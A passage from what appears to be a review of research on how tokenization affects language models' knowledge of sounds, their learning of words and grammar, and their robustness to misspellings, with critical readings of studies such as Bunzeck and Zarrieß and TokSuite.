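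The weak effect on direct questions somewhat supports the simpler explanation. A person who knew that a word began with a vowel sound could use that knowledge for both tasks. But a model might encode the sound and fail to use it in an unfamiliar kind of question, as models do with letters.

Words that almost never follow "a" or "an" would provide a better test. The verb "uses" begins with the letter u but the sound of y, and people rarely write an article before it. If the direction grouped "uses" with "university" rather than "apple", the model would have to be using something other than the article, such as the word's spelling together with what it has learned about similar words.

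Rhymes offer another way to test whether a model has learned a word's sounds or only which article comes before it, because the article doesn't depend on how the word ends. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B to identify the sounds in words that are single tokens. It was right for about 96% of the words, compared with 42% when they replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The 42% is surprisingly high, since random numbers contain no information about a word's sounds. The probe may have memorized many of the words, or the score may give credit for partly correct answers, so the 96% may also overstate how much the embeddings contain about sounds.

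Their experiment on the model's behavior is more informative. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", but changed that token's embedding by subtracting the probe's direction for the vowel in "leet" and adding its direction for the vowel in "let". As they made the change larger, the predicted rhymes tended to switch to words with the new vowel. The model evidently uses these directions to find rhymes, but the directions could partly reflect letters rather than sounds, because English usually spells the two vowels differently.

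McLaughlin and colleagues examined a part of the model that copies information from the word to be rhymed to the place where the model writes its answer. For "plush", the tokens this part makes more likely included an Arabic token for the sound "sh", and for "clean", they included a Hindi token that sounds like "een". This evidence does not depend on English spelling, because the tokens share no letters with the English words. A model could learn such links from names written in several scripts, but it would then still be grouping tokens by sound across writing systems.

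The paper also reports that the directions for vowels partly match the chart phoneticians use, which arranges vowels by tongue position. Front vowels mostly fell on one side and back vowels on the other, with some clear exceptions. These results come from one small model and a few examples, so it would be risky to conclude that language models in general have a map of sounds.

In a sense, everything a text-only model knows about sound comes from which words appear together in text. If the model combined these patterns so that a single direction affected articles, rhymes and spelling mistakes, it would make sense to say that the direction records a sound. The article direction has been shown to affect only articles.

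### Which sounds may follow one another

Rhymes and the choice of article depend on the sounds of existing words. Phonotactics also covers words that don't exist. For instance, "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, an example that *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs* (2020) attributes to Chomsky and Halle.

A simple way to score such words is to count which sounds follow each pair of sounds in a dictionary. The score of a word is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

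S(w) = log P(sound 1 | start) + log P(sound 2 | start, sound 1) + log P(sound 3 | sounds 1 and 2) + …

"Blick" gets a reasonable score because many English words begin with "bl", while "bnick" gets a very low one because none begin with "bn". *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (Ku and Pierrehumbert, 2026) used this method to test whether models are sensitive to phonotactics.

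One study trained small BERT models on 10 million and 100 million words, about half of them from transcripts of speech. One version took ordinary spelling as input. The other three took phonetic symbols with no spaces between words, and two of these also had marks for pauses or intonation. All four used BPE, with a vocabulary of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Most tokens in the phonetic text were two or three sounds long.

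Each test pair consisted of a real word and an invented one, and the researchers checked which was assigned the higher probability by the model. In some pairs, the two had similar phonotactic scores, which measure how typical a word's sounds are of English. In another 2,000, the invented word had the higher score. When the scores were similar and the real word consisted of several tokens, the models trained on 100 million words assigned the real word the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the invented word had the higher score, the model trained on spelling did so 49.6% of the time, and the three trained on phonetic symbols only 40% to 44%.

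So the phonetic models often ranked a typical-sounding invented word above an odd-sounding real one. Ku and Pierrehumbert mainly treat this as a warning about earlier tests of word knowledge. In one of those tests, the real word had the more typical sounds in 70% of pairs, so a model could score well without having learned any words. But the result also suggests that models can learn which sounds go together even when BPE groups the sounds into tokens.

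Word length could explain part of this result. The phonotactic score and the model's score are both sums, so longer words tend to get lower values on both. If the odd-sounding real words were longer than the invented ones, a model might reject them for that reason alone. Each model also had only one training run. And because the invented words were built from common English sequences, the test shows a preference for typical words over unusual ones but doesn't test whether a model rules out impossible words such as "bnick".

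### Models that read one sound at a time

Most research on phonotactics avoids subwords. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) consider subword models unsuitable for studying individual sounds and point out that few tests of sound knowledge exist for languages other than English. They trained small GPT-2 models on phonetic transcripts of speech that children hear in 31 languages. Each sound was a token, and the transcripts had no word boundaries, so "what do you see" became one unbroken string.

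If a model has learned which sounds go together, it should predict the next sound more easily inside a word than at the start of a new one. Goriely and Buttery placed word boundaries where the model's prediction was most uncertain or most often wrong, or where the model gave a high probability to the end of the utterance. This worked better with a trained model than with an untrained one in every language tested. The probability of the utterance ending was usually the best signal, probably because sounds that can end an utterance can also end a word.

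A probe could also detect from the internal states whether a sound was the last in its word, even for words that were not in the probe's training data. About 180,000 words of text were enough, and more data and larger models improved the results only slightly. The models may be partly recognizing familiar words, so finding boundaries does not test phonotactics alone. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) reports that probes can extract certain properties of sounds from such models, although each sound enters the model as an arbitrary number, just as words do in ordinary models.

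Vowel harmony is a harder case because the vowels that have to match may be several sounds apart, so a score based on three sounds in a row can miss it. Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, studied transformers that read one sound at a time and learned to inflect words in seven languages. They looked for properties of sounds in the embeddings of single sounds and in the model's internal states after it had read the whole word.

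Properties that matter for neighboring sounds were easy to find in the embeddings. The Hungarian embeddings, for example, recorded whether a sound was long or short, which can change when an ending follows. Astrach and Pinter found little information about vowel harmony in the Turkish and Hungarian embeddings, but probes could detect from the later states whether the vowels of an invented word matched. This makes sense because harmony is a property of the whole word, not of any one sound.

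As with letter counts, the probes may have done the comparing themselves, so they do not show that the models prefer words with matching vowels. Kim and Lee's Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because the model itself had to choose an ending. The model used ordinary tokens, which suggests that a model can follow at least one harmony rule without reading separate sounds. But Turkish spelling shows the vowels clearly, and the experiment tested only one very common ending.

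### What is missing for ordinary language models

There is little evidence about phonotactics in models that read ordinary subwords, and most of it is indirect. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), researchers had a language model write programs that generate words resembling those of a given language, then compared the generated words with the sound patterns of 49 real languages. The intended language was the closest match in 4 of 10 cases, which is far better than chance, but the results were poor in 5. However, a model can write such a program from what it has read about a language in grammar books, so the results don't show whether it follows the same patterns when it writes text in that language.

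*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on invented Italian words. Sixty Italians saw a real word and two invented ones, and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning to the real one. For *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), the options were *enfi* and *mavinchi*. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, matched people's choices 49% to 59% of the time, and only one of them did significantly better than chance. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, matched people's choices 66.3% of the time.

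Tokenization is a plausible reason. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word *mesetta* into mes + etta, which isolates a real Italian ending, but splits *silargloipe* into sil + arg + lo + ipe, none of which is an obvious clue to meaning. The comparison favors fastText, however, because the original experiment used it to choose the words. Chen and colleagues tested links between form and meaning rather than which sequences of sounds are permitted. All the invented words followed Italian spelling patterns, so the models never had to reject an impossible one.

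None of these studies tests an ordinary subword model on many pairs like "blick" and "bnick" and compares it with a model trained on the same text letter by letter. Such an experiment would have to account for how the tokenizer splits the invented words. If it split "blick" into bl + ick and "bnick" into b + nick, the model might give the impossible word a higher probability because it contains the familiar token "nick". Phan and colleagues' method, which adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that cover a string, would reduce this problem.

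A test would also have to separate sound from spelling. A model that gives "bnick" a low probability may have learned only that no English word begins with the letters bn. No English word begins with ck either, but readers can easily pronounce "ckat", because it sounds like "cat", while they would struggle with "bnat". If a subword model gave words like "ckat" higher probabilities than words like "bnat", after adjusting for how common the letter pairs are elsewhere, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about sound.

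## Does tokenization change how a model learns words and grammar?

Children recognize many words before they can follow the grammar of a sentence. Researchers who use language models to study language acquisition want to know whether models learn in the same order. Tokenization could affect the answer, because a subword model starts training with thousands of words and word fragments already in its vocabulary.

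Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested this with a task that psychologists call lexical decision, which is to say which of two strings is a real word. They used a program to turn 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare English words into plausible non-words of the same length, such as "monding" from "sending". (Such lists are hard to get right. The paper's opening example of a non-word, "moggie", is a British word for a cat.)

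Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained six small models on 10 million words from the BabyLM corpus, a collection of speech and simple text meant to resemble what children encounter. Three models read single characters, and three read BPE subword tokens from a vocabulary of about 8,000. Each character model had the same number of layers and the same width as one of the BPE models. They also tested two GPT-2 models trained by others on 100 million words, and the Pythia models, which were trained on far more text.

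Each word appeared in three settings: after a single space, in a sentence that originally contained it, and in a sentence where it didn't belong. A model got a pair right if the real word had the lower surprisal. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right, first for frequent words and then for rare ones, where guessing would give 50% in both cases.

| Model | No context | Fitting sentence | Unfitting sentence |
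|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, 0.5M parameters | 97.6 / 83.0 | 98.2 / 84.3 | 98.0 / 83.1 |
| Characters, 22M | 99.0 / 93.3 | 99.8 / 94.7 | 99.0 / 92.5 |
| Subwords, 2.5M | 70.9 / 58.4 | 86.7 / 70.9 | 78.6 / 67.7 |
| Subwords, 30M | 83.6 / 68.6 | 92.7 / 81.1 | 83.7 / 76.1 |
| GPT-2, characters | 98.7 / 97.3 | 99.8 / 99.4 | 98.0 / 96.3 |
| GPT-2, subwords | 35.6 / 79.1 | 99.0 / 99.2 | 84.7 / 86.9 |
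| Pythia 1.4B, subwords | 87.8 / 81.6 | 97.9 / 97.9 | 76.5 / 84.7 |

Without context, a character model with half a million parameters beat a subword model nearly 3,000 times its size. The subword models came close to the character models only when they had a fitting sentence as context.

### Words first, or both at once

Bunzeck and Zarrieß also tested the models at about 19 points during training, both on these words and on BLiMP, the collection of English grammar pairs. The character models learned frequent words very quickly and rare words a little later, and their grammar scores improved only after that. In the subword models, word and grammar scores rose together. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that word learning in subword models depends on learning syntax, whereas character models, like children, learn words first.

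However, two of the three character models learned hardly any grammar. They finished with 52.7% and 51.1% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, so only the largest model, with 62.1%, shows much of an order in learning words and grammar.

The correlations between word and grammar scores are also hard to interpret. Accuracy on frequent words had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on subject–verb agreement in the largest subword model, but only 0.35 in the largest character model. However, the character model was nearly perfect on frequent words from early in training, so that score could barely rise along with its agreement score. For rare words, which it learned more slowly, the correlation was 0.73. The character model may learn words faster without learning them more separately from grammar.

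### An average that can favor the non-word

Much of the gap between the two kinds of model could come from how the researchers scored the words. The surprisals of a word's tokens add up to the surprisal of the word, but the software that Bunzeck and Zarrieß used divides the total by the number of tokens. This makes no difference to a character model, because "sending" and "monding" both have seven letters. For a subword model it can reverse the answer, as in this example with invented numbers:

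| Tokens | Surprisal of each token (bits) | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| mond + ing | 15, 3 | 18 | 9 |

The sums differ by 6 bits, so this model gives "sending" 2⁶ = 64 times the probability of "monding". But "monding" scores better when the bits are averaged, because "ing" is easy to predict after "mond" and lowers the average.

Several of the results look like effects of averaging. GPT-2 with subwords chose the real word in only 35.6% of the frequent pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so something made it prefer the non-words. Frequent words are often single tokens, while rare words, like non-words, tend to be split into several. Averaging should therefore lower accuracy most on frequent words, and the same GPT-2 got 79.1% of the rare pairs right. In a fitting sentence, the single token for a frequent word is no longer surprising, and GPT-2's score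 rose to 99%.

The problem should return when a word appears in a sentence it doesn't fit, and in those sentences the Pythia models did six to eight points worse on frequent words than on rare ones. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that these models make strong predictions about the next word, which a misplaced word contradicts. That explains why a real word is surprising in such a sentence, but an invented word should be even more surprising.

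Averaging can't explain everything, since without context the Pythia models and the small subword models did better on frequent words. The paper's first version, from February 2025, reports only averaged scores, so it doesn't rule out the problem. It does mention that the tokenizer split non-words into more pieces than real words more often than it split them into fewer.

Later work supports the concern, though it doesn't retest these words. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that such comparisons are still biased after dividing by length, and that the bias then depends on tokenization. For the same reason, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) had used sums for whole sentences instead of dividing by the number of tokens. It found no systematic link between a sentence's number of tokens and the models' preferences.

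Summing token log-probabilities has its own bias when the texts are single words. Even an untrained model that treats all tokens alike gives a string a much higher probability as one token than as two, so the sum favors the word with fewer tokens, which is usually the real one. The average would be a tie. Comparing only pairs with equal numbers of tokens would avoid both problems, but it would leave out most of the frequent words, because they are usually single tokens and invented words almost never are.

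People are also slower to reject non-words made of real words, so a preference for familiar pieces is not always a flaw in the measure. *Analyzing Cognitive Plausibility of Subword Tokenization* (2023) gives the example of "catchwind", which a WordPiece tokenizer splits into catch + wind. People took 788 milliseconds on average to respond and were right 82% of the time. For "brithbloom", which the tokenizer splits into br + ith + blo + om, they took 693 milliseconds and were right 97% of the time.

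Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite earlier results that conflict. In 2024, Goriely and colleagues used a different set of words and reported scores of 70% for an ordinary GPT-2 and nearly 90% for one that reads characters. But in another 2025 study, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and two colleagues found that ordinary subword Llama models chose correctly almost every time, while models reading phonetic symbols did so only 60% to 70% of the time. Subword models have scored from 36% to nearly 100% on versions of the same task. The studies differed in their word lists, models and scoring, so these figures don't show which difference matters most.

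Character models seem to learn very early which strings of letters are English words. It is much less certain how badly subword models do at this. Subword models also have little need to learn this skill. If "sending" is a single token, the model never has to put the word together from letters, so training hardly requires it to tell "sending" from a nonword like "monding".

### One verb form in two pieces

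Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, provide evidence about the order of learning without comparing different tokenizers. They followed Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten training runs for each size, and tested whether the models matched verbs to their subjects. In some test sentences, another noun comes between the subject and verb, as in "The athlete near the bikes knows". For some verbs, the singular and plural forms are both single tokens. For others, such as "admire", the plural is one token and the singular "admires" is two.

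The models went through roughly the same phases with both groups. At first they preferred the more common verb form, whatever the subject was. For every verb except "be", that is the form without -s. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. This improved their scores on simple sentences but lowered them on some sentences where the nearest noun was not the subject. Later, they improved on all the sentences. With verbs like "admires", these changes generally came later in training.

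Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models learn to match one-token verbs to the preceding noun earlier because they need only the previous token to do it. To predict the second token of "admires", a model has to look two tokens back, and earlier research found that models learn to use single preceding tokens before they learn longer patterns. If they are right, tokenization delays a grammatical rule for some verbs but not for others within the same model.

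Michaelov and Arnett added up the token scores, which puts the two-token singular at a disadvantage and could account for part of the delay. Averaging them instead overcorrected, so after the early part of training the two-token form always beat the one-token form, even when it was wrong. The same bias may have affected "sending" and "monding".

### Four tokenizers on ten million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. For the 2025 competition, *Linguistic Units as Tokens* (Fusco, Piccini Bianchessi et al., 2025) compared BPE with three tokenizers designed to follow the structure of words.

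SylliTok cuts words into syllables, such as ba + na + na. ParadigmFinder looks for roots that take the same set of endings, such as "walk" and "play", which both take -s, -ed and -ing. MorPiece looks for places where many different continuations are possible. The last two borrow a threshold from the linguist Charles Yang's theory of how children decide that a pattern is general. A pattern that could apply to N words counts as general if it has no more than N / ln N exceptions, which allows 21 exceptions for 100 verbs.

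The table compares GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words. The second column is an F1 score for how well the tokenizer's splits match morpheme boundaries. The last three columns are correlations (multiplied by 100) with human data from two wug tests and with the ages at which children learn words.

| Tokenizer | Match with morphemes | BLiMP | Invented adjectives | Invented past tenses | Age of learning |
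|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 23.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 | −5.0 | 11.7 |
| ParadigmFinder | 34.0 | 65.2 | −43.1 | −2.6 | 16.3 |
| MorPiece | 26.8 | 63.5 | 37.6 | 12.1 | −25.6 |
| SylliTok | 15.0 | 63.1 | 33.1 | −29.4 | −31.7 |

BPE had the best grammar score, but all the scores are within 3.3 points of each other. ParadigmFinder's tokens matched morphemes best, but its model's choices for invented adjectives ran opposite to people's. Fusco and colleagues see an advantage for their tokenizers in tests of meaning, and MorPiece scored 64.4% on tracking objects as a text describes them being moved, against 13.9% for BPE. Guessing on that test gives about 20%, so BPE's score is little evidence of what its model had learned.

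These comparisons are loosely controlled. The organizers supplied the BPE model as a baseline, so it may differ from the others in more than its tokenizer. The vocabularies also differ in size, and Fusco and colleagues converted their training text to lowercase. Each tokenizer has only one score, so a gap of one or two points on BLiMP could easily be due to chance.

### Learning where to cut

Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, dropped the fixed tokenizer and had the model learn its cuts during training. SubSegGPT reads the text as characters but predicts it in pieces of up to five letters. The word "dogs" can be cut in eight ways, from "dogs" in one piece to d + o + g + s. The model computes a probability for each cut T and adds them all up to get the probability of the text S:

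p(S) = Σ p(T), over all the ways T of cutting S

Training raises this total, which shifts weight toward the cuts that make the text easiest to predict. A second model, SubSegDeBERTa, does the same for hidden words, using the text on both sides. Some of the cuts the models learned fell between morphemes, as in play + ing, and others did not, as in jumpi + ng. The learned cuts matched morpheme boundaries better than random cuts did, but worse than Morfessor's.

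The table gives BLiMP scores for these models and for models of similar design with ordinary BPE tokens.

| Training text | GPT-2 | SubSegGPT | DeBERTa | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 65.2 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| 100 million words | 74.7 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.2 |

Gains of 3.5 to 4.3 points at 100 million words are large for this kind of change. Meyer credits the learned cuts, but other differences could also explain the gains. The new models trained with a learning rate ten times as high as that of the baselines, which kept their standard settings. Meyer chose the higher rate by trying several on samples of the competition's own tests, and found that the choice noticeably affected the results. The new models also take in every letter, so some of the gain may come from reading characters rather than learning where to cut. Testing an ordinary character model with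 the same settings would help separate these explanations.

### How much of the difference lasts

The best evidence on final grammar scores is in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's appendix, where the results are the opposite of those in their word tests. After training on 10 million words, the subword models scored higher on BLiMP than the matching character models by 7.1, 13.5 and 2.4 points, from the smallest pair to the largest. The two GPT-2 models, trained on 100 million words, scored 77.8% with subwords and 77.4% with characters.

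Subwords therefore seem to help a model learn grammar early, but most of this advantage disappears as the model trains on more text. One likely reason for the advantage is that subwords put fewer tokens between related words. A noun and its verb may be three subwords apart but 20 characters apart. The small models also had a window of 128 tokens, so those trained on characters saw only about 25 words at a time and had less context to learn from.

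Larger models with different subword tokenizers still differ by a few points. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) compared two variants of the SlotPrice tokenizer, with three training runs for each. One variant trailed the other on BLiMP by 4.0 points in models with 85 million parameters and by 2.9 points in models with 996 million. The gap on word forms shrank from 6.9 points to 3.1. Vocabulary size and training length also changed between the two model sizes, so the paper doesn't attribute the narrowing to morphology or to scale alone.

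Training on more text didn't make up for how the weaker variant split it into tokens. In models of 387 million parameters, this variant fitted over 50% more text into the same number of tokens, yet it scored 3.6 points lower than the other variant when both trained on equal numbers of tokens, and 4.5 points lower when both trained on equal amounts of text. Yavuz and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in billion-parameter models, where BPE compressed English better than Unigram but did worse on grammar.

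Tokenization mainly changes how a model progresses as it learns English grammar, and it usually changes the final BLiMP score by a few points. Those differences are hard to interpret. BLiMP builds its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes them for having little variety in structure and often making no sense. Michaelov and Arnett add that a program that looks only at short runs of words can do well on several BLiMP tests. A model could therefore gain a few points by learning more of these runs, without understanding syntax any better.

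### Models as stand-ins for children

If tokenization changes a model's learning path, researchers who use that path to study how children learn language have to justify their choice of tokens. BPE is hard to justify for this purpose because the tokenizer counts strings throughout the training text and turns the most common words into units before the model sees its first sentence, while children have to find the words themselves. When a subword model learns words and grammar together, it may be only because the tokenizer had already identified many of the words.

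Character models are more plausible in this respect, but they still get help that children don't, because written text has spaces between words and speech has no such gaps. The models that Goriely and Buttery trained on unbroken strings of sounds come closer to a child's task. The BabyLM corpus is also only partly made of what children hear. In the 10-million-word version from 2025, 29% came from conversations with children and 26% from books in Project Gutenberg.

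Direct comparisons with children do not consistently favor any tokenizer. In Fusco and colleagues' results, the order in which the BPE baseline learned words correlated weakly and positively with the order in which children learn them (11.7). In Meyer's study, the GPT-2 baseline for the same amount of text had a negative correlation (−12.2), and both of Meyer's models scored zero. Because the sign changed between two such similar baselines, ParadigmFinder's score of 16.3 is weak evidence that it learns words as children do.

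Tokenization also affects how well language models predict adults' reading times. In *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, Oh and Schuler (2025) varied token size and compared word surprisal with reading times. A vocabulary of 8,000 tokens gave the best predictions for ordinary text. Garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", initially lead readers to a wrong interpretation. For these sentences, models with larger tokens generally assigned higher surprisal at the point where that interpretation fails. The best tokenizer for modeling readers may therefore depend on the kind of sentence.

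*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) recommends that researchers first decide which units their theory is about, such as words or sounds, and then compute surprisal for those units, whatever tokens the model uses. This would remove some scoring artifacts, such as an average that favors "monding", but it wouldn't change what the model had learned by each point in training. To support a claim that children and models learn words before grammar for the same reasons, researchers would need to find that order in models with several different tokenizers. So far it has appeared mainly in models that read characters.

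## How well do models cope with variant and faulty spelling?

Readers usually understand a word despite a typo, a missing accent or a dialect spelling, but such a small change can give a language model a very different input. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctro" typed for "doctor".

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
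| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

With the first three tokenizers, the two spellings share no tokens. ByT5's tokenizer works on bytes, so the typo only swaps the last two tokens.

*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives a similar example from informal speech, where "doing" may be one token but "doin" may be split into two, "do" and "in". Missing accents also change the tokens, as when someone typing Turkish on an English keyboard writes "s" for "ş". A very common misspelling, such as "teh", may get a token of its own, and a model can then learn to treat it like "the".

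### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

TokSuite, which Altıntaş and colleagues first posted in 2025 and published in 2026, measures how much this matters. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters (not counting embeddings) that differ only in their tokenizers. The tokenizers come from existing projects and have vocabularies of 259 to about 256,000 tokens. The models share a design, a training collection and a random initialization, and a token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same embedding in each. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

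The main test has 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions with typos, dialect words, added accents and other changes. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science, for about 5,000 items in total. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

relative loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

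The table gives each model's loss as a percentage of its original score, first for English and then for the other languages. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has therefore lost 20%. A negative loss means the model did better on the altered questions. The overall average also includes accents, unusual scripts, scientific notation and decorative lettering.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Changes in word form | Typos and other noise | Overall |
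|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8 / 1 | 23 / −7 | 10 / 18 | 17 |
| ByT5 | 4 / 6 | 27 / 4 | 14 / 18 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 / 10 | 25 / 8 | 15 / 24 | 26 |
| Tekken | 18 / 3 | 31 / 10 | 14 / 21 | 27 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 / 8 | 24 / 4 | 15 / 21 | 24 |

TokenMonster, which had the lowest overall loss, is an unusual tokenizer that looks ahead in the text and revises its splits. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was built from English text alone. ByT5 tied for second place with three subword tokenizers. ByT5 did best on English spelling and grammar errors but slightly worse than average on changes in word form. The word-form items replace "Google is" with "Google's", for example, so they test whether a model can handle a different form, not whether it can produce one.

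Some errors lead to wrong answers without breaking up any words. When "weak" replaced "week" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models got it wrong, although both words have their own tokens. An error can even cause a tokenizer to isolate a word's root. The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 split the Turkish *saatteki* ("in the hour") into sa + atte + ki, but they split the incorrect *saatdeki* into saat + de + ki, where *saat* is the root. This doesn't seem to have helped much, since the two models lost 21% and 29% on Turkish grammar errors, compared with an average of 13%.

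The effect of accents depends on the language. Adding the optional vowel marks that Farsi writers usually leave out lowered the models' performance by 41% on average, while using a wrong accent in Italian, such as é for è, lowered it by only 10%. Typing Turkish on an English keyboard led to a 16% drop, and historical English spellings such as "capitall" led to a 20% drop. Dialects lowered performance by 30% in Farsi, 15% in Turkish and 12% in Italian, but they also use different words, so the tokenizer is not the only possible reason for the dialect results.

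### Less to lose

The formula for relative loss favors models that did badly on the original questions. Guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so a weak model's accuracy has less room to fall. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested released models, and among the multilingual ones, a small XGLM model had the smallest loss (9%) but had answered only half of the original questions correctly.

TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy of the 14 on the original questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. Losing 17% of its accuracy would leave it with about 63% on the altered questions. The same calculation gives about 64% for the average model and 62% for ByT5's. These figures are rough because the averages weight the questions differently, but they suggest that TokenMonster's model did about as well as the others on altered text and worse on clean text.

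The same problem arose when Altıntaş and colleagues applied Phan and colleagues' method for recovering letter probabilities to the Gemma 2 model. Its loss of accuracy on altered questions fell from 26% to 17%, the same as TokenMonster's. But its accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so it probably answered fewer of the altered questions correctly than before.

Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that consistency explains TokenMonster's result, because it uses the same token for "hello" whether or not a space comes before it. Antall and Saha's controlled test in Amharic found some benefit from giving related words a shared token. TokSuite has no such control, and TokenMonster also differs from the other tokenizers in its training text, its method and its lack of pre-tokenization. It separates accents from letters before it splits the text into tokens, which may be why its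 model did slightly better on Turkish without accents than with them.

### The same number of tokens, but not the same text

All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, but tokens differ in length, so the amount of text varied. ByT5's model trained on 100 gigabytes, TokenMonster's on 216, Llama 3.2's on 452 and XGLM's on 477. Using the same text for every model would also have made the comparison uneven, because ByT5's model would have needed more than four times as many training steps as Llama 3.2's.

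To check whether the amount of training text mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on identical text. The models' overall losses were 23% to 25%, close to the 22% to 26% for the same tokenizers in the main experiment. But the check did not include TokenMonster or ByT5, whose models had been trained on the least text.

The check also shows that the results in individual columns are unstable. Gemma 2's loss on English spelling and grammar errors fell from 14% to zero, although its model trained on only about 5% fewer tokens than before. The loss for Comma, another subword tokenizer, rose from 5% to 15%. ByT5's loss of 4%, compared with an average of 11%, could therefore be partly luck. The main test also uses only 40 base questions, and a model that doesn't know an answer is likely to miss many versions of the same question.

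The overall averages are steadier. Three training runs with Llama 3.2's tokenizer but different starting values gave losses of 24%, 26% and 27%. TokenMonster's 17% is well below that range, but ByT5's 22% is only just below it.

### Does size help?

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. The table gives their accuracy on the original questions, followed by their losses, all in percent.

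| Parameters | Original accuracy | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Typos and noise, English | Typos and noise, other languages | Decorative lettering | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 57 | 26 |
| 1 billion | 87 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 59 | 26 |
| 7 billion | 93 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 60 | 22 |

The largest model's losses on English errors and typos were less than half those of the smallest. The paper's conclusion that the tokenizer matters more than size may be true of the overall average, but not of ordinary misspellings. The average obscures the effect of size on misspellings because it includes changes such as decorative lettering, where size made no difference.

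More training probably helps too. The released multilingual models, trained on far more text, lost an average of 3% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with 11% for the TokSuite models. One released model, Qwen3 8B, did slightly better with the errors than without them. The released models differ from the TokSuite models in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

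Other studies also find small losses in larger models. *LiteToken* (2026) tested misspellings chosen to produce BPE's junk tokens, which are rarely used leftovers of its merges. "Asssembly", for instance, becomes ass + sembly. Such misspellings in questions lowered Qwen3 8B's results by 1.78% and Qwen3 32B's by 0.98%. Removing the junk tokens from the vocabulary reduced these losses to 0.82% and 0.29%. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that earlier translation models did much worse on noisy text, though training on such text helped. It also reports that GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans.

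Instruction tuning may also contribute. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models without this training could not write sensible text after a prompt split into single characters. At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. The models gained this ability once developers fine-tuned them on example conversations. However, the split prompts contained no spelling mistakes, and in TokSuite the instruction-tuned versions of small models were only sometimes more robust.

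### Ignoring a spelling or noticing it

Whether a model should be robust to spelling variation depends on the task. The difference between "learned" and "learnt" does not matter when judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but it can help determine whether two texts have the same author.

Wegmann and colleagues tested whether the same tokenizer suits both tasks where spelling should not affect the answer and tasks where the form of the text matters. They trained BERT models with 110 million parameters, each with a different BPE tokenizer. The tokenizers differed in the text used to build the vocabulary, the pre-tokenization rules and the vocabulary size. The first group of tasks included judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases, which the researchers repeated with simulated typos and dialect grammar. The second included identifying authors, dialects and learners' errors. The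 table gives average scores for each vocabulary size.

| Vocabulary | Meaning, original text | Meaning, with typos | Meaning, with dialect | Tasks that depend on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 61.9 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 |

The smallest vocabulary gave the worst results on everything except text with typos, where it gave the best. A tokenizer with only 500 tokens cuts most words into small pieces, so a typo changes only some of those pieces. With 128,000 tokens, most words stay whole, and a typo can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. Dialect did much less damage than typos, probably because the simulated dialects mainly changed the grammar, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", and left most words intact.

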